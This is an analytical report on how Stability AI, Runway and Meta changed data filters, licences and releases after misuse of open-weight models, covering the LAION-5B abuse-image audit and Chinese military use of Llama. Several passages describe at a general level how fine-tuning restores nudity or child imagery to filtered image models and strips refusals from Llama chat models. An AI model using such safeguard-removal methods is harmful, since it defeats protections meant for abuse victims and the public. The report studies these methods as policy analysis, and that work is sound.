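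According to the model card, Stability AI made version 2.1 by training version 2.0 further. The version 2.0 base model had trained for 1.4 million steps on the strictly filtered data, and Stability AI added 220,000 steps with the threshold at 0.98. For the higher-resolution model it added 55,000 steps at 0.1 and then 155,000 at 0.98, and Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, gives the same figures. The looser filter therefore applied to about 14% of the base model's training steps and 8% of the higher-resolution model's. The card's section on training data still gives the threshold as 0.1, so someone who read only that section would think the filter had not changed.

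Stability AI took three months to respond to misuse and thirteen days to respond to complaints, but that comparison exaggerates the difference. Mostaque had pointed out that it is much easier to add something to a trained model than to take it out. To remove the nudity, the company trained a new model from scratch, whereas it could loosen the filter by training the existing model a little longer. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) reports that training version 2.0 took 150,000 GPU hours. Mostaque had given the same figure for the original model, at about $4 an hour, or roughly $600,000 in total. At that price, a developer will probably wait to apply a new data filter until it is training a new model anyway.

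Users had a fair complaint about lost pictures of people, but a threshold of 0.5 would have restored the swimmers in the example while still excluding anything the classifier rated more likely than not to be unsafe. At the new threshold of 0.98, an image could stay in the training data even if the classifier gave it a 97% probability of being pornographic. (Classifiers' scores are often poor estimates of probability, so the real effect may have been smaller.) Stability AI did not explain in its announcement why it raised the threshold so far. The company kept a filter, and with it some of Mostaque's original policy, but it gave up most of the safety margin once customers objected to the results.

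### Whether the filter reduced misuse

Three groups of researchers compared how often the old and new versions produced nudity. They used prompts from I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts for testing whether image models produce inappropriate pictures, and counted the results automatically. Gandikota and colleagues tested version 2.0, while *Selective Amnesia* (2023) and *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) tested version 2.1.

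| Study | What it counted | Version 1.4 | Version 2.0 or 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | Images with exposed body parts | 796 | 417 |
| *Selective Amnesia* | Exposed female breasts | 295 | 154 |
| *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* | All explicit detections | 376 | 197 |

All three found a fall of about 48%. *Selective Amnesia* also tested each model by generating 1,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a naked person", and the number of exposed female breasts fell from 1,389 to 685. The newer model was less likely to produce nudity, but a user who asked for it could still get it after a few attempts.

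The similar results for versions 2.0 and 2.1 suggest that the looser threshold brought back little of the nudity, although the studies counted different things, so the match is limited evidence. The new text encoder may also explain part of the fall. All three groups were promoting their own methods for removing nudity from a finished model, so they had some interest in showing that filtering the data works badly.

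These tests measured what the models produced from a fixed list of prompts. None counted abusive images in circulation, so they don't show whether the filter reduced misuse. There is good reason to doubt that it did, because version 1 remained available, and version 1.5 stayed on its publisher's official page long after version 2 came out. One Reddit user told others not to panic about version 2.0, because they would soon be able to generate naked celebrities again and "anyway you already can".

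People who preferred version 2 could fine-tune it. Creţu and colleagues report that this usually takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor, and three to ten ordinary photographs are enough to teach a model what a particular person looks like. Their own experiments tested Mostaque's other option, removing images of children from the training data. For legal and ethical reasons, they tried to generate a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for abuse images.

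Creţu and colleagues first tried more than 20 automatic methods of finding pictures of children in a dataset. The best method found 94% of them, which would still leave millions in a dataset of billions of pictures. The researchers then trained image models from scratch on filtered data. A user needed at most 12 prompts to have a high chance of getting a child wearing glasses, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. After the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 1,000 pictures of children, users needed roughly as many prompts as with an unfiltered model. Fine-tuning could succeed even if the original filter had missed nothing. They concluded that current methods of filtering out children give open-weight models no protection.

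Their experiments did not test a nudity filter, but pornography is easy to collect, and someone could fine-tune version 2 on it in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute's more encouraging result for filtered data may not apply to nudity, because a model trained on millions of images of clothed people already has most of the capability required to draw a naked person.

Stability AI continued to filter its training data, and in 2024 it told NTIA that removing unsafe content from that data was part of its "first line of defense" against misuse. In the same submission, it acknowledged that developers of open models may have "limited visibility or control over downstream activity", so the company could not easily find out whether the filter had worked.

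## Stability AI's licence changes and the withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stability AI changed the terms of its open models several times between 2022 and 2025, mostly to set who had to pay. Only the change of 31 July 2025 clearly added a prohibition, on sexually explicit content, and the company gave no specific reason for it. Before that ban, an audit had found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, the dataset behind the first Stable Diffusion models. Eight months after the audit, Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face and said it was retiring old research models.

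### Who pays and what is forbidden

The first Stable Diffusion licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, cost nothing and allowed commercial use, but it came with a list of forbidden uses. Stability AI (2023) called it an "ethical use license" in a statement to the US House of Representatives. In Stability AI's *Stable Safety*, a page about its safeguards, the company sums up its ethical use licence as a ban on "unlawful or exploitative use". The main changes since 2022 are:

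| Terms | Who pays | What is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022: first licence | Nobody | Unlawful or exploitative use |
| December 2023: membership | Commercial users, from $20 a month | Uses listed in a separate policy |
| June 2024: Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Commercial users, from $20 a month | No known change |
| July 2024: Community License | Businesses with yearly revenue above $1 million | No known change |
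| July 2025: revised use policy | No change | Adds sexually explicit content |

Stability AI introduced its membership scheme to raise money. When Mostaque announced it in mid-December 2023, *Stability AI Launches Commercial Membership Tiers for Generative AI Model Access* (2023) pointed out that more than a year had passed since the company raised $101 million. Hobbyists and researchers could still use the core models free, professionals paid $20 a month, and large companies negotiated a price. Stability AI said the membership would play "a pivotal role in funding our future research", and Mostaque told VentureBeat that nothing would change for existing users. The licence for non-commercial users is dated 6 December, two weeks before Stanford University published its audit, so the audit's publication cannot have prompted it.

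One clause in that licence did make later restrictions easier. Stability AI (2023) required users to follow an acceptable use policy on its website "as may be updated from time to time", which let the company change the rules for a model after releasing it. In 2022 the licence itself listed the forbidden uses, so the company could not simply add one for people who already had the model.

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium came out on 12 June 2024 on similar terms. The Decoder (2024) reported that a creator licence started at $20 a month, and that companies needed an enterprise licence once they reached $1 million in revenue, $1 million in investment or a million monthly users. Stability AI then relaxed these terms in a new Community License, dated 5 July 2024. In its *License Update*, the company admitted that the commercial licence had "caused some confusion and concern". It made the model free for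 businesses with yearly revenue of up to $1 million and removed all limits on how many images people could make.

An illustrator earning $40,000 a year from pictures made with Stability AI's newest model would have paid nothing in 2022, $20 a month in early 2024, and nothing again from July. The company was looking for a price its users would accept, and the changes had little to do with misuse.

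In the July post, Stability AI conceded that the new model had problems with "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set". Users had made similar complaints about version 2.0 in 2022, after the nudity filter removed many pictures of people. A filter may also have caused the new model's problems, but the company didn't say so.

### The ban on sexually explicit content

Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) took effect on 31 July 2025. Its section on sexually explicit content lists non-consensual intimate images, illegal pornography, and "content relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence". The last category includes legal pornography of adults who do not exist. The policy applies to people who run the weights on their own machines under any of the company's newer licences, as well as to customers of its hosted services.

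Stability AI says it may cut off violators' access to its products. This would have little effect on someone who already has the weights on a laptop, but websites have more to lose. Civitai, a site where people share image models and the pictures they make with them, announced two days before the deadline that it would remove Stability AI's core models from its image generator. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) described the ban on sexually explicit content as a new restriction and acknowledged that users were frustrated. The change therefore affected people who used the models through someone else's website, but it is less clear that it affected version 1.5, which Runway had released under the 2022 licence.

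The policy gives only a general purpose, "safe and responsible use". By 2025 there was plenty of evidence that people were using open image models to make fake nudes and sexual images of children, and a ban on sexual content fits that evidence. But Stability AI had already told reporters in 2023 that it prohibited using its models to create child sexual abuse material. The 2025 change mainly added a ban on legal sexual content, which goes well beyond the reported abuse.

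Much of the rest of the policy reflects EU law. It also forbids social scoring, predicting crimes from personality traits, inferring emotions at work and building facial recognition databases without consent. These bans closely follow the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices, and the policy took effect two days before the Act's rules for general-purpose AI. The list did not include pornography at the time, so it does not explain the policy's clause on sexual content. The link between misuse and that clause is a weak inference, as the company may simply have wanted to avoid being associated with pornography.

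Stability AI has since revised the policy again. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded a version dated 30 September 2026, in which the company still promises to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities.

### The audit of LAION-5B

Researchers had good evidence of misuse before anyone audited the dataset. In June 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse, and Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children, published *Generative ML and CSAM*. They reported that people were already using open image models to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). That October the Internet Watch Foundation examined more than 11,000 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. It judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

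David Thiel, the Observatory's chief technologist, then examined the training data after a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher. Champandard had found an entry in LAION-5B whose Spanish caption seemed to describe child exploitation. He also noticed that someone had flagged a suspicious entry to Hugging Face in August 2022 and that an engineer on the dataset had not replied until March 2023. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes a 2021 chat in which LAION's lead engineer said they had tried to remove links to such material but "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

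LAION-5B contains links to pictures, with captions and other data, but no pictures. American law also bars most institutions from looking at abuse images, even to check them. Thiel therefore needed a way to find the images without viewing them:

1. He concentrated on entries that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe. In all he examined more than 32 million of the dataset's 5.85 billion entries.
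2. He ran the linked pictures through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that reduces each picture to a short code, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. The code changes little when someone resizes a picture, so the tool can recognise altered copies.
3. He sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images, for confirmation.
4. He searched for pictures similar to the confirmed ones. LAION-5B comes with a numerical description of each picture, and similar pictures have similar numbers. In one part of the dataset, 27 PhotoDNA matches led to 2,773 search results, as MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reported.

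Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, also used exact-match hashes and classifiers. He found 3,226 suspected abuse images, about one in every 1.8 million entries, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. He considered the suspected total a significant undercount because many links had died, the lists of known images were incomplete, and LAION's classifier had missed some unsafe images.

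The audit found illegal images in a dataset, which is different from finding that someone has misused a model. Thiel thought the images in LAION-5B probably had some influence on models, but not necessarily a drastic one, because models can make abuse images without having seen any. He was more worried about images that appeared repeatedly, since a model might learn to reproduce a particular victim's likeness.

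It is also uncertain how many of the images were used to train Stable Diffusion, whose developers used only parts of LAION-5B. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that a Stability AI spokesperson would not say whether those parts contained any of the images.

Thiel advised anyone with a training set built from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned. He also wanted models based on the older Stable Diffusion, mainly versions without safeguards, "deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", according to his report as quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre pointed to the limits of this advice, saying "We can't take that back", as quoted in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and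 Hadero, 2023).

### The cleaned dataset

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford released the audit. It complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg rather than from Stanford, which had known about the images for weeks or months. LAION said it could have acted sooner if Stanford had told it. The complaint is reasonable, although LAION's own engineers had known of the risk since 2021.

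On 30 August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. It had obtained about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links, mostly from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, along with Thiel's list (LAION, 2024). It compared these with hashes it had computed for the original dataset in early 2023, so its staff never had to open a suspicious link. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that outside experts had confirmed.

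Anyone with the old version of the dataset could compare it with a cleaned one and find the illegal links, so LAION removed millions of other entries at the same time. The milder of the two cleaned versions omits about 65 million entries that had very high scores for unsafe content and suspicious words in their captions. The stricter one omits about 176 million, including most of the pornography. Both still contain more than five billion entries.

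LAION called its count of 2,236 links an upper bound and said it refuted claims of "many thousands". Many of the links were probably dead by then, so fewer still worked. But the count is an upper bound only for images that child-protection groups had already catalogued, and LAION's hashes matched only exact copies of a file, so a resized copy could be missed. Thiel's count of 3,226 suspected images and LAION's count of links measure different things, and neither is a reliable total.

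### Stability AI's reply

Stability AI responded to the audit mainly by distancing itself from version 1.5. It said that Runway had released that version, and it told The Register that it had disagreed with the decision. This account has some support, because Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the model down when Runway published it, according to *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page. But the company complained that Runway had leaked its intellectual property, without mentioning children, and it soon withdrew the request. Stability AI was also involved in making the model, since it paid for the computing power to train it, according to IEEE Spectrum.

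The company also said that it had trained its own models on a filtered part of LAION-5B. LAION later found that the overwhelming majority of the abuse images it matched scored above 0.99 on its classifier, which Stability AI had also used for version 2. So even the loose threshold of 0.98 in version 2.1 would have excluded most of them. It would still have missed some, since Thiel gave LAION hashes for 92 images that scored below 0.95.

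In its full statement to 404 Media, Stability AI said it "only hosts versions of Stable Diffusion that include filters on its API". Those filters did not cover downloaded weights, and abuse images came mostly from downloaded weights. The company's statement to Forbes, preserved by the AI Incident Database, that it was "not aware of any confirmed cases of CSAM on our platform" was likewise limited to its own platform.

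### Runway removes version 1.5

Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after the audit. Thiel had called it the most popular model for generating explicit imagery and, as The Register reported, linked its lasting popularity to users' dislike of version 2.0. People downloaded version 1.5 from Hugging Face more than six million times in the month before its removal, according to a count cited by IEEE Spectrum.

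Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. The company called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still public.

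IEEE Spectrum published an article by AI safety experts who had also asked Hugging Face why it hosted Stable Diffusion 1.5. A spokesperson replied that the site did not tolerate abuse material and encouraged people to use a safer version. When the experts checked again, the model was gone. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model and suggested they ask Runway, which did not reply. The experts wrote that the removal came "seemingly in response to our questions".

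Runway's explanation may be partly true. Its statement refers to several models and to code, which suggests a general clear-out, and Runway may well have stopped maintaining a model from 2022. But age alone is an odd reason to delete a model with six million monthly downloads, because Runway could have marked it as unsupported and left it online.

The timing points to outside pressure, and not only from the researchers' questions. That Wednesday, French prosecutors had charged Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, partly over abuse images that users had allegedly shared there. Earlier in August, San Francisco's city attorney had sued a group of websites that make fake nudes. Runway's executives had good reason to worry about being held responsible for a model with version 1.5's reputation.

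Concern about child abuse images therefore probably explains the removal, or at least its date. This is an inference, because Runway mentioned neither the audit nor any misuse. It is also unclear whether the abuse images people were making with the model mattered more than those that might have been in its training data. The audit had been public since December, so its findings alone do not explain why Runway acted in August. Runway was also withdrawing an old model, so its decision is not evidence that it changed how it released new ones.

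The removal did little to make the model harder to get. Civitai continued to offer it, along with hundreds of models derived from it, and told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove version 1.5 only if there was evidence of misuse. Copies also stayed on Hugging Face. One was still online in 2026, and its page, *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, included instructions for running the model and a note that it mirrored Runway's deleted page.

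### Promises on child safety

Stability AI made its most explicit response to this kind of misuse in April 2024, four months after the audit. It joined Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others in adopting principles drawn up by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, an organisation that works on the social effects of technology. Thorn (2024) announced the agreement on 23 April. The companies promised to consider child safety when they develop, release and maintain their models. The principles include removing abuse images from training data and limiting the distribution of models that people use to make such images.

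Stability AI gave its reason in *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, where it said it had joined an effort to prevent people from misusing generative AI to commit "sexual harms against children" and promised to publish a progress report every year from 2025. It has also joined the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child abuse, and uses the Internet Watch Foundation's list of known abuse images.

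Misuse explains these commitments better than it explains any of the licence changes. By April 2024, three reports within a year had described abuse images made with open models or found in training data. Stability AI gave this problem as its reason, but did not name a particular report or model. The company probably also wanted to avoid bad publicity, since few large AI companies would have wanted to be missing from the list of signatories.

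It is harder to show that the promises changed a release. Stability AI had been filtering sexual images out of its training data since version 2.0, well before it signed. It published Stable Diffusion 3 Medium seven weeks after the announcement, which left little time to train a model differently. Checking its training data against the Internet Watch Foundation's list could make a real difference, and LAION now recommends that developers do this. But Stability AI says on its safety page only that it uses the list to prevent "the spread of criminal images online".

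The principles were also voluntary, and signatories interpreted them differently. Civitai had signed in April too and was still offering version 1.5 in August.

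## Meta's Llama: the 2023 leak and the reports of Chinese military use

In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and within days someone posted the weights online. Two US senators asked Meta what it would change. In July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, far more widely. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at Chinese military institutes had built an assistant on a Llama model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta continued to publish the weights of its next Llama models and kept the prohibition in their terms, but allowed the US military to use Llama.

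### The leak and the senators' letter

Meta's release of LLaMA was more open than OpenAI's hosted access to GPT-3 but more restricted than Stability AI's full release of Stable Diffusion. Researchers could apply for the weights and, if Meta approved them, run the model on their own machines. Meta said this would help researchers study problems such as bias and misinformation. The restriction depended on every recipient keeping the files private, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent.

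On 6 June 2023 the leaders of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They accepted that open models help outsiders find and fix flaws and keep a few large companies from dominating AI. But they thought Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread, and accused it of releasing the model with hardly any safeguards.

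The senators had little evidence that anyone had misused LLaMA. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford University had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot its researchers built from LLaMA, after it gave false and troubling answers, but that was a fault in the chatbot rather than misuse. The letter also reported that, when asked to write a note from someone posing as a person's son and asking for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. This shows that LLaMA could help a fraudster, but it isn't evidence that any fraudster had used it. The senators conceded that the full extent of abuse "remains to be seen".

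Their clearest examples came from other models, including pornographic deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion. They also listed malware, phishing and fraud involving ChatGPT, a closed model, which weakens the case against open weights in particular. They argued, however, that developers can respond more effectively to abuse of a closed model than of an open one.

In one of their nine questions, the senators asked whether Meta had changed its policies, practices or plans for sharing models because of LLaMA's spread, and what it had learned. They also asked how Meta was tracking misuse, including fraud and spam aimed at users of its own platforms, and whether it had considered hosted access or a restricted environment where researchers could use a model without downloading the weights.

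They asked for answers by 15 June. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI". Later that month VentureBeat reported that Meta was preparing a version of the model for commercial use.

### What Meta changed in Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July under a licence that required users to follow an acceptable use policy (Meta, 2023). Users no longer had to be researchers, and most businesses could use the model for free. To get it on Hugging Face, people had to share their contact details with Meta and accept the terms.

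Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits fraud, spam, malware, harassment and the misuse of personal information, all of which the senators had mentioned. It also prohibits military use and espionage, which their letter did not mention. Most developers' policies contain similar prohibitions, so the overlap is weak evidence that the letter influenced Meta.

The safety training is a more interesting change because the senators had complained that LLaMA would answer dangerous requests. Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. According to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), the risks Meta hoped to reduce this way closely match the uses it forbids. Someone who wanted a model without refusals could still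 download the base version, which lacked this training, or fine-tune the chat version to remove them.

The letter can hardly explain Llama 2's safety training, since the model came out only six weeks later. The leak might have influenced the safety training, but Meta had begun training Llama 2 in January, before the first LLaMA was public. Meta also had a commercial reason for the safety training, because a company doesn't want its chatbot to insult customers or help them commit crimes, whether or not an earlier model has leaked. Any link between the leak and the safety training is therefore inferred and weak.

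Meta may have drawn another lesson from the leak, that vetting recipients achieves little if one careless or uncooperative recipient can give the weights to everyone. A developer who accepts this can either stop handing out weights or stop trying to control who has them. The senators' questions pointed towards the first option, but Meta chose the second. It had its own reasons, since the leak had given developers around the world a capable model to build on, and Meta's chief AI scientist had said that open models were key to the company's commercial success.

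Meta also played down the danger. The day after Llama 2's release, Taylor (2023) reported in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually…* that Clegg, the company's president of global affairs, thought the hype had run ahead of the technology. On that view, the leak had done little harm and gave Meta no reason to restrict the next model.

### ChatBIT

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a military assistant built on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Some worked at two institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Others were at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. The paper attracted wide attention only on 1 November, when Reuters published Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

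The researchers fine-tuned the model for conversation and question answering on military subjects. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and give commanders reliable information for operational decisions. They planned to later explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

It is unclear which Llama model the ChatBIT researchers used. Reuters called it Llama 2 13B and said Meta had released it in February 2023, but Llama 2 came out in July. The February model was the first LLaMA, which also had a 13-billion-parameter version. If the researchers used Llama 2, they could have downloaded it like anyone else and ignored the terms. If they used the first LLaMA, they needed either Meta's approval or a leaked copy, so ChatBIT may have resulted from the leak.

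According to Pomfret and Pang, the paper reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model when ChatBIT's base model came out. The researchers did not explain how they measured this. Even if the figure is right, a high score on military questions would not make ChatBIT nearly as good as GPT-4 in general, because a model trained on military conversations should do well on such questions. The researchers also did not say whether anyone was using ChatBIT, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities.

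The training data consisted of only 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) used to train most large models, and doubted that the researchers had achieved much. If each record contained 500 tokens, the total would be 50 million, or 0.005% of a trillion.

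Pineau's comparison is a little unfair, because Meta had already trained the model underlying ChatBIT to use language, and fine-tuning takes far less data than the original training. A set of 100,000 conversations could well be enough to make a model answer in the style of a staff officer. It is much less likely to make a small model good at assessing military intelligence, and the published claims give no reason to think it did.

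ChatBIT was one of several examples. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker that the United States links to the PLA, wrote that they had used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic jamming. A June 2024 paper described using Llama to process large amounts of data for the police. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, told Reuters that this was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically trying to use open language models for military purposes.

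ChatBIT therefore counts as observed misuse in one sense, because researchers used Llama for something Meta's terms prohibited and published the work. Nobody has shown that it harmed anyone. The evidence also comes entirely from what the researchers chose to publish, and a military that had built something useful from Llama would have good reason to keep it secret.

### "Unauthorized" and "irrelevant"

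Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of the company's models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also said that the role of a single, outdated American model was "irrelevant" to the competition between the United States and China. It did not promise to change its licences or later releases in either statement.

Montgomery was right about the policy, but Meta could do little to enforce it. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company cannot see how people use a model they have downloaded, so it learns of a military project only if someone publishes it. Meta could in principle sue over a breach of its licence, but a lawsuit would be unlikely to stop an institute of the Chinese armed forces.

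The second answer was probably correct about ChatBIT, which was built on a small model that Meta had since replaced with much better ones. It was less reassuring about the newer models, because a research institute that had ignored the terms of an earlier Llama model could ignore theirs too. The newer models included Llama 3.1, which Meta had released in July 2024 and which had a version with 405 billion parameters.

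### Opening Llama to the US military

On 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. *Meta Now Allows Military Agencies to Access Its AI Software* reported that the exception also covered security agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

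Meta had almost certainly begun this work before the reports about ChatBIT, although the timing makes it look like a response to them. Fourteen companies were involved, and they could not have made these arrangements over a weekend. Clegg wrote that Lockheed Martin "has incorporated Llama into its AI Factory" and was already using it to write code and analyse data. Oracle was building a tool on Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was fine-tuning the model for missions such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries’ vulnerabilities".

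Clegg did not say when Meta had made the decision. The company had told the US government in March that agencies were building tools on Llama 2, but Meta (2024) described those tools as ways to improve efficiency and public services, so they do not show when it made the military exception. The Reuters report might still have affected when Meta announced the exception. Reuters had interviewed Montgomery before publishing, so Meta knew the story was coming and had an obvious interest in being seen to help the American side.

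Clegg wrote in his post that China and other competitors were racing to develop their own open models, and that it was better for the world to build on American ones. He did not mention ChatBIT. If the Chinese research influenced the decision at all, it encouraged Meta to give more people access to Llama. Misuse would still have affected a developer's decision, but in the opposite direction to the one the senators had hoped for.

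*Meta Now Allows Military Agencies to Access Its AI Software* says that the exception appears to violate Meta's own policy. Meta can legally make exceptions, because the ban is a term in its licence and it can grant different terms to others. On its FAQ page, Meta invites government agencies and their partners to ask about prohibited uses and promises to consider them case by case. The ethical objection is harder to answer. The exception makes the ban depend on who the user is, but Meta lists military use among activities "that present a risk of death or bodily harm", and that risk is no smaller when the user is an American contractor.

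### The use policies compared

If ChatBIT had changed Meta's approach to licensing, the change should appear in the policies that came after November 2024. Meta publishes a new policy with each version of Llama, and the military clause is easy to follow from one to the next:

| Model | Release | Military clause | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Bans military and nuclear uses, espionage, and activities under US arms-export rules | First in this comparison |
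| Llama 3 | April 2024 | Same | No important change |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Same | Licence allows use of the model's output to train other models |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Adds activities under US laws on biological and chemical weapons | Bans removing safeguards; excludes the EU from some rights |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Same as Llama 3.2 | No important change |

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the military clause of Llama 2's policy word for word, and Meta used the clause again for Llama 3.1. The main additions came with Llama 3.2, which Meta released on 25 September 2024, five weeks before the Reuters report. They remained in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, the first policy for a new generation of Llama after ChatBIT became widely known. Meta released Llama 3.3 between these two versions, in December 2024, and the *LLAMA 3.3 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*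 also required users to follow a use policy. If Meta changed the military clause for that version, it changed it back within four months.

One of the September additions does fit a known kind of misuse. In the Llama 3.2 policy, Meta prohibited any action to "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". People had been fine-tuning open models to remove their refusals, and Meta may well have had them in mind. However, Meta gave no reason for the clause in the policy, and its lawyers could have added it without any particular case prompting them. The clause also has nothing to do with the PLA, whose researchers were already breaking the rules by using Llama for military work.

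Meta could have responded to ChatBIT more narrowly by excluding organisations linked to the PLA from Llama's licence. The PLA would probably have ignored the exclusion, but a Chinese university or company that wanted to keep good relations with American partners might not have. Since Llama 3.2, Meta has withheld the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people living in the EU and companies based there. It was in dispute with European regulators at the time. It did not apply a geographical restriction to China, whose armed forces had been using its model.

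Meta's 2026 models have different licences. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that in August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0. This standard software licence lists no forbidden uses, so it does not ban military work. Muse Glimmer has more than twice as many parameters as the model behind ChatBIT. For the larger Muse Spark Open, released in October, Meta wrote its own Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says this licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model free, and does not mention military use.

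Meta did not change its licence clause on military use after the ChatBIT report, and it later released a newer model under a licence with no such clause. Neither fact suggests that the report made Meta stricter.

### Would withholding Llama have hindered China?

Meta had argued against restricting open models well before Reuters reported on ChatBIT. In March 2024, it warned in comments to NTIA that technologies from other countries might become the global norm if American companies held back. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024) reported that Clegg had told an interviewer that others would fill the vacuum. His post in November added that a common standard for open AI models would probably emerge, as it had with the operating systems Linux and Android, whether or not the United States took part. He wanted the open models that the world built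 on to be American.

This is a serious argument. China had plenty of capable AI researchers, and CSET had counted 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general artificial intelligence. William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, told Reuters he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar", because its best scientists worked so closely with American ones. Withholding Llama would have deprived researchers and small companies everywhere of a useful model, while a Chinese military institute could have built its assistant on another one. NTIA's marginal-risk test counts only the harm Llama added beyond those alternatives.

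Later events have strengthened the argument. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, wrote in October that if not for two new American models, one of them Muse Spark Open, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western ones. A PLA researcher choosing a base model in 2026 does not particularly need an American one.

But Llama may still have made a difference in 2023, when there were fewer good open models. The ChatBIT researchers presumably chose a Llama model because it was better, cheaper or easier to adapt than the alternatives they knew of, and Meta's work may have saved them months. Hosting Llama instead of releasing its weights would not have stopped China from developing military AI, but it would have let Meta close the researchers' account.

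Meta's claims about the value of its models also changed over time. In July 2023 Clegg called language models "quite stupid". Sixteen months later he wrote that they could help the United States track terrorist financing, plan operations and strengthen its cyber defences. ChatBIT's developers wanted their model for much the same kinds of work. These positions can be reconciled, since the models had improved and American contractors had newer versions and more money. It is harder to argue both that Llama is important to American security and that Chinese access to it hardly matters. Fortune (2024) read Clegg's post as perhaps above all an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the correct one. Meta had a commercial interest in persuading the government of that.

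Under this argument, evidence of misuse also has little bearing on whether to release a model. If Chinese researchers can always use another model, Meta's decision doesn't depend on whether ChatBIT was a failed experiment or a working military system. Any developer of an open model can make the same argument by pointing to other developers' models, as the Grover team did in 2019. The argument is strongest for a model no better than those people can already download, and weaker for the best open model available, which has no equal substitute.

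By October 2026 Meta was no longer apologetic about Chinese use of its models. Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, said he expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open, and Kitson reports that he saw foreign adoption of the model's core principles as a good outcome. Wang was talking about developers in general, not the PLA, so he did not contradict Montgomery's 2024 statement. In practice, though, Meta cannot welcome Chinese developers and exclude the PLA, because anyone in China who downloads the weights can pass them to the PLA, and two of the institutions behind ChatBIT were universities.

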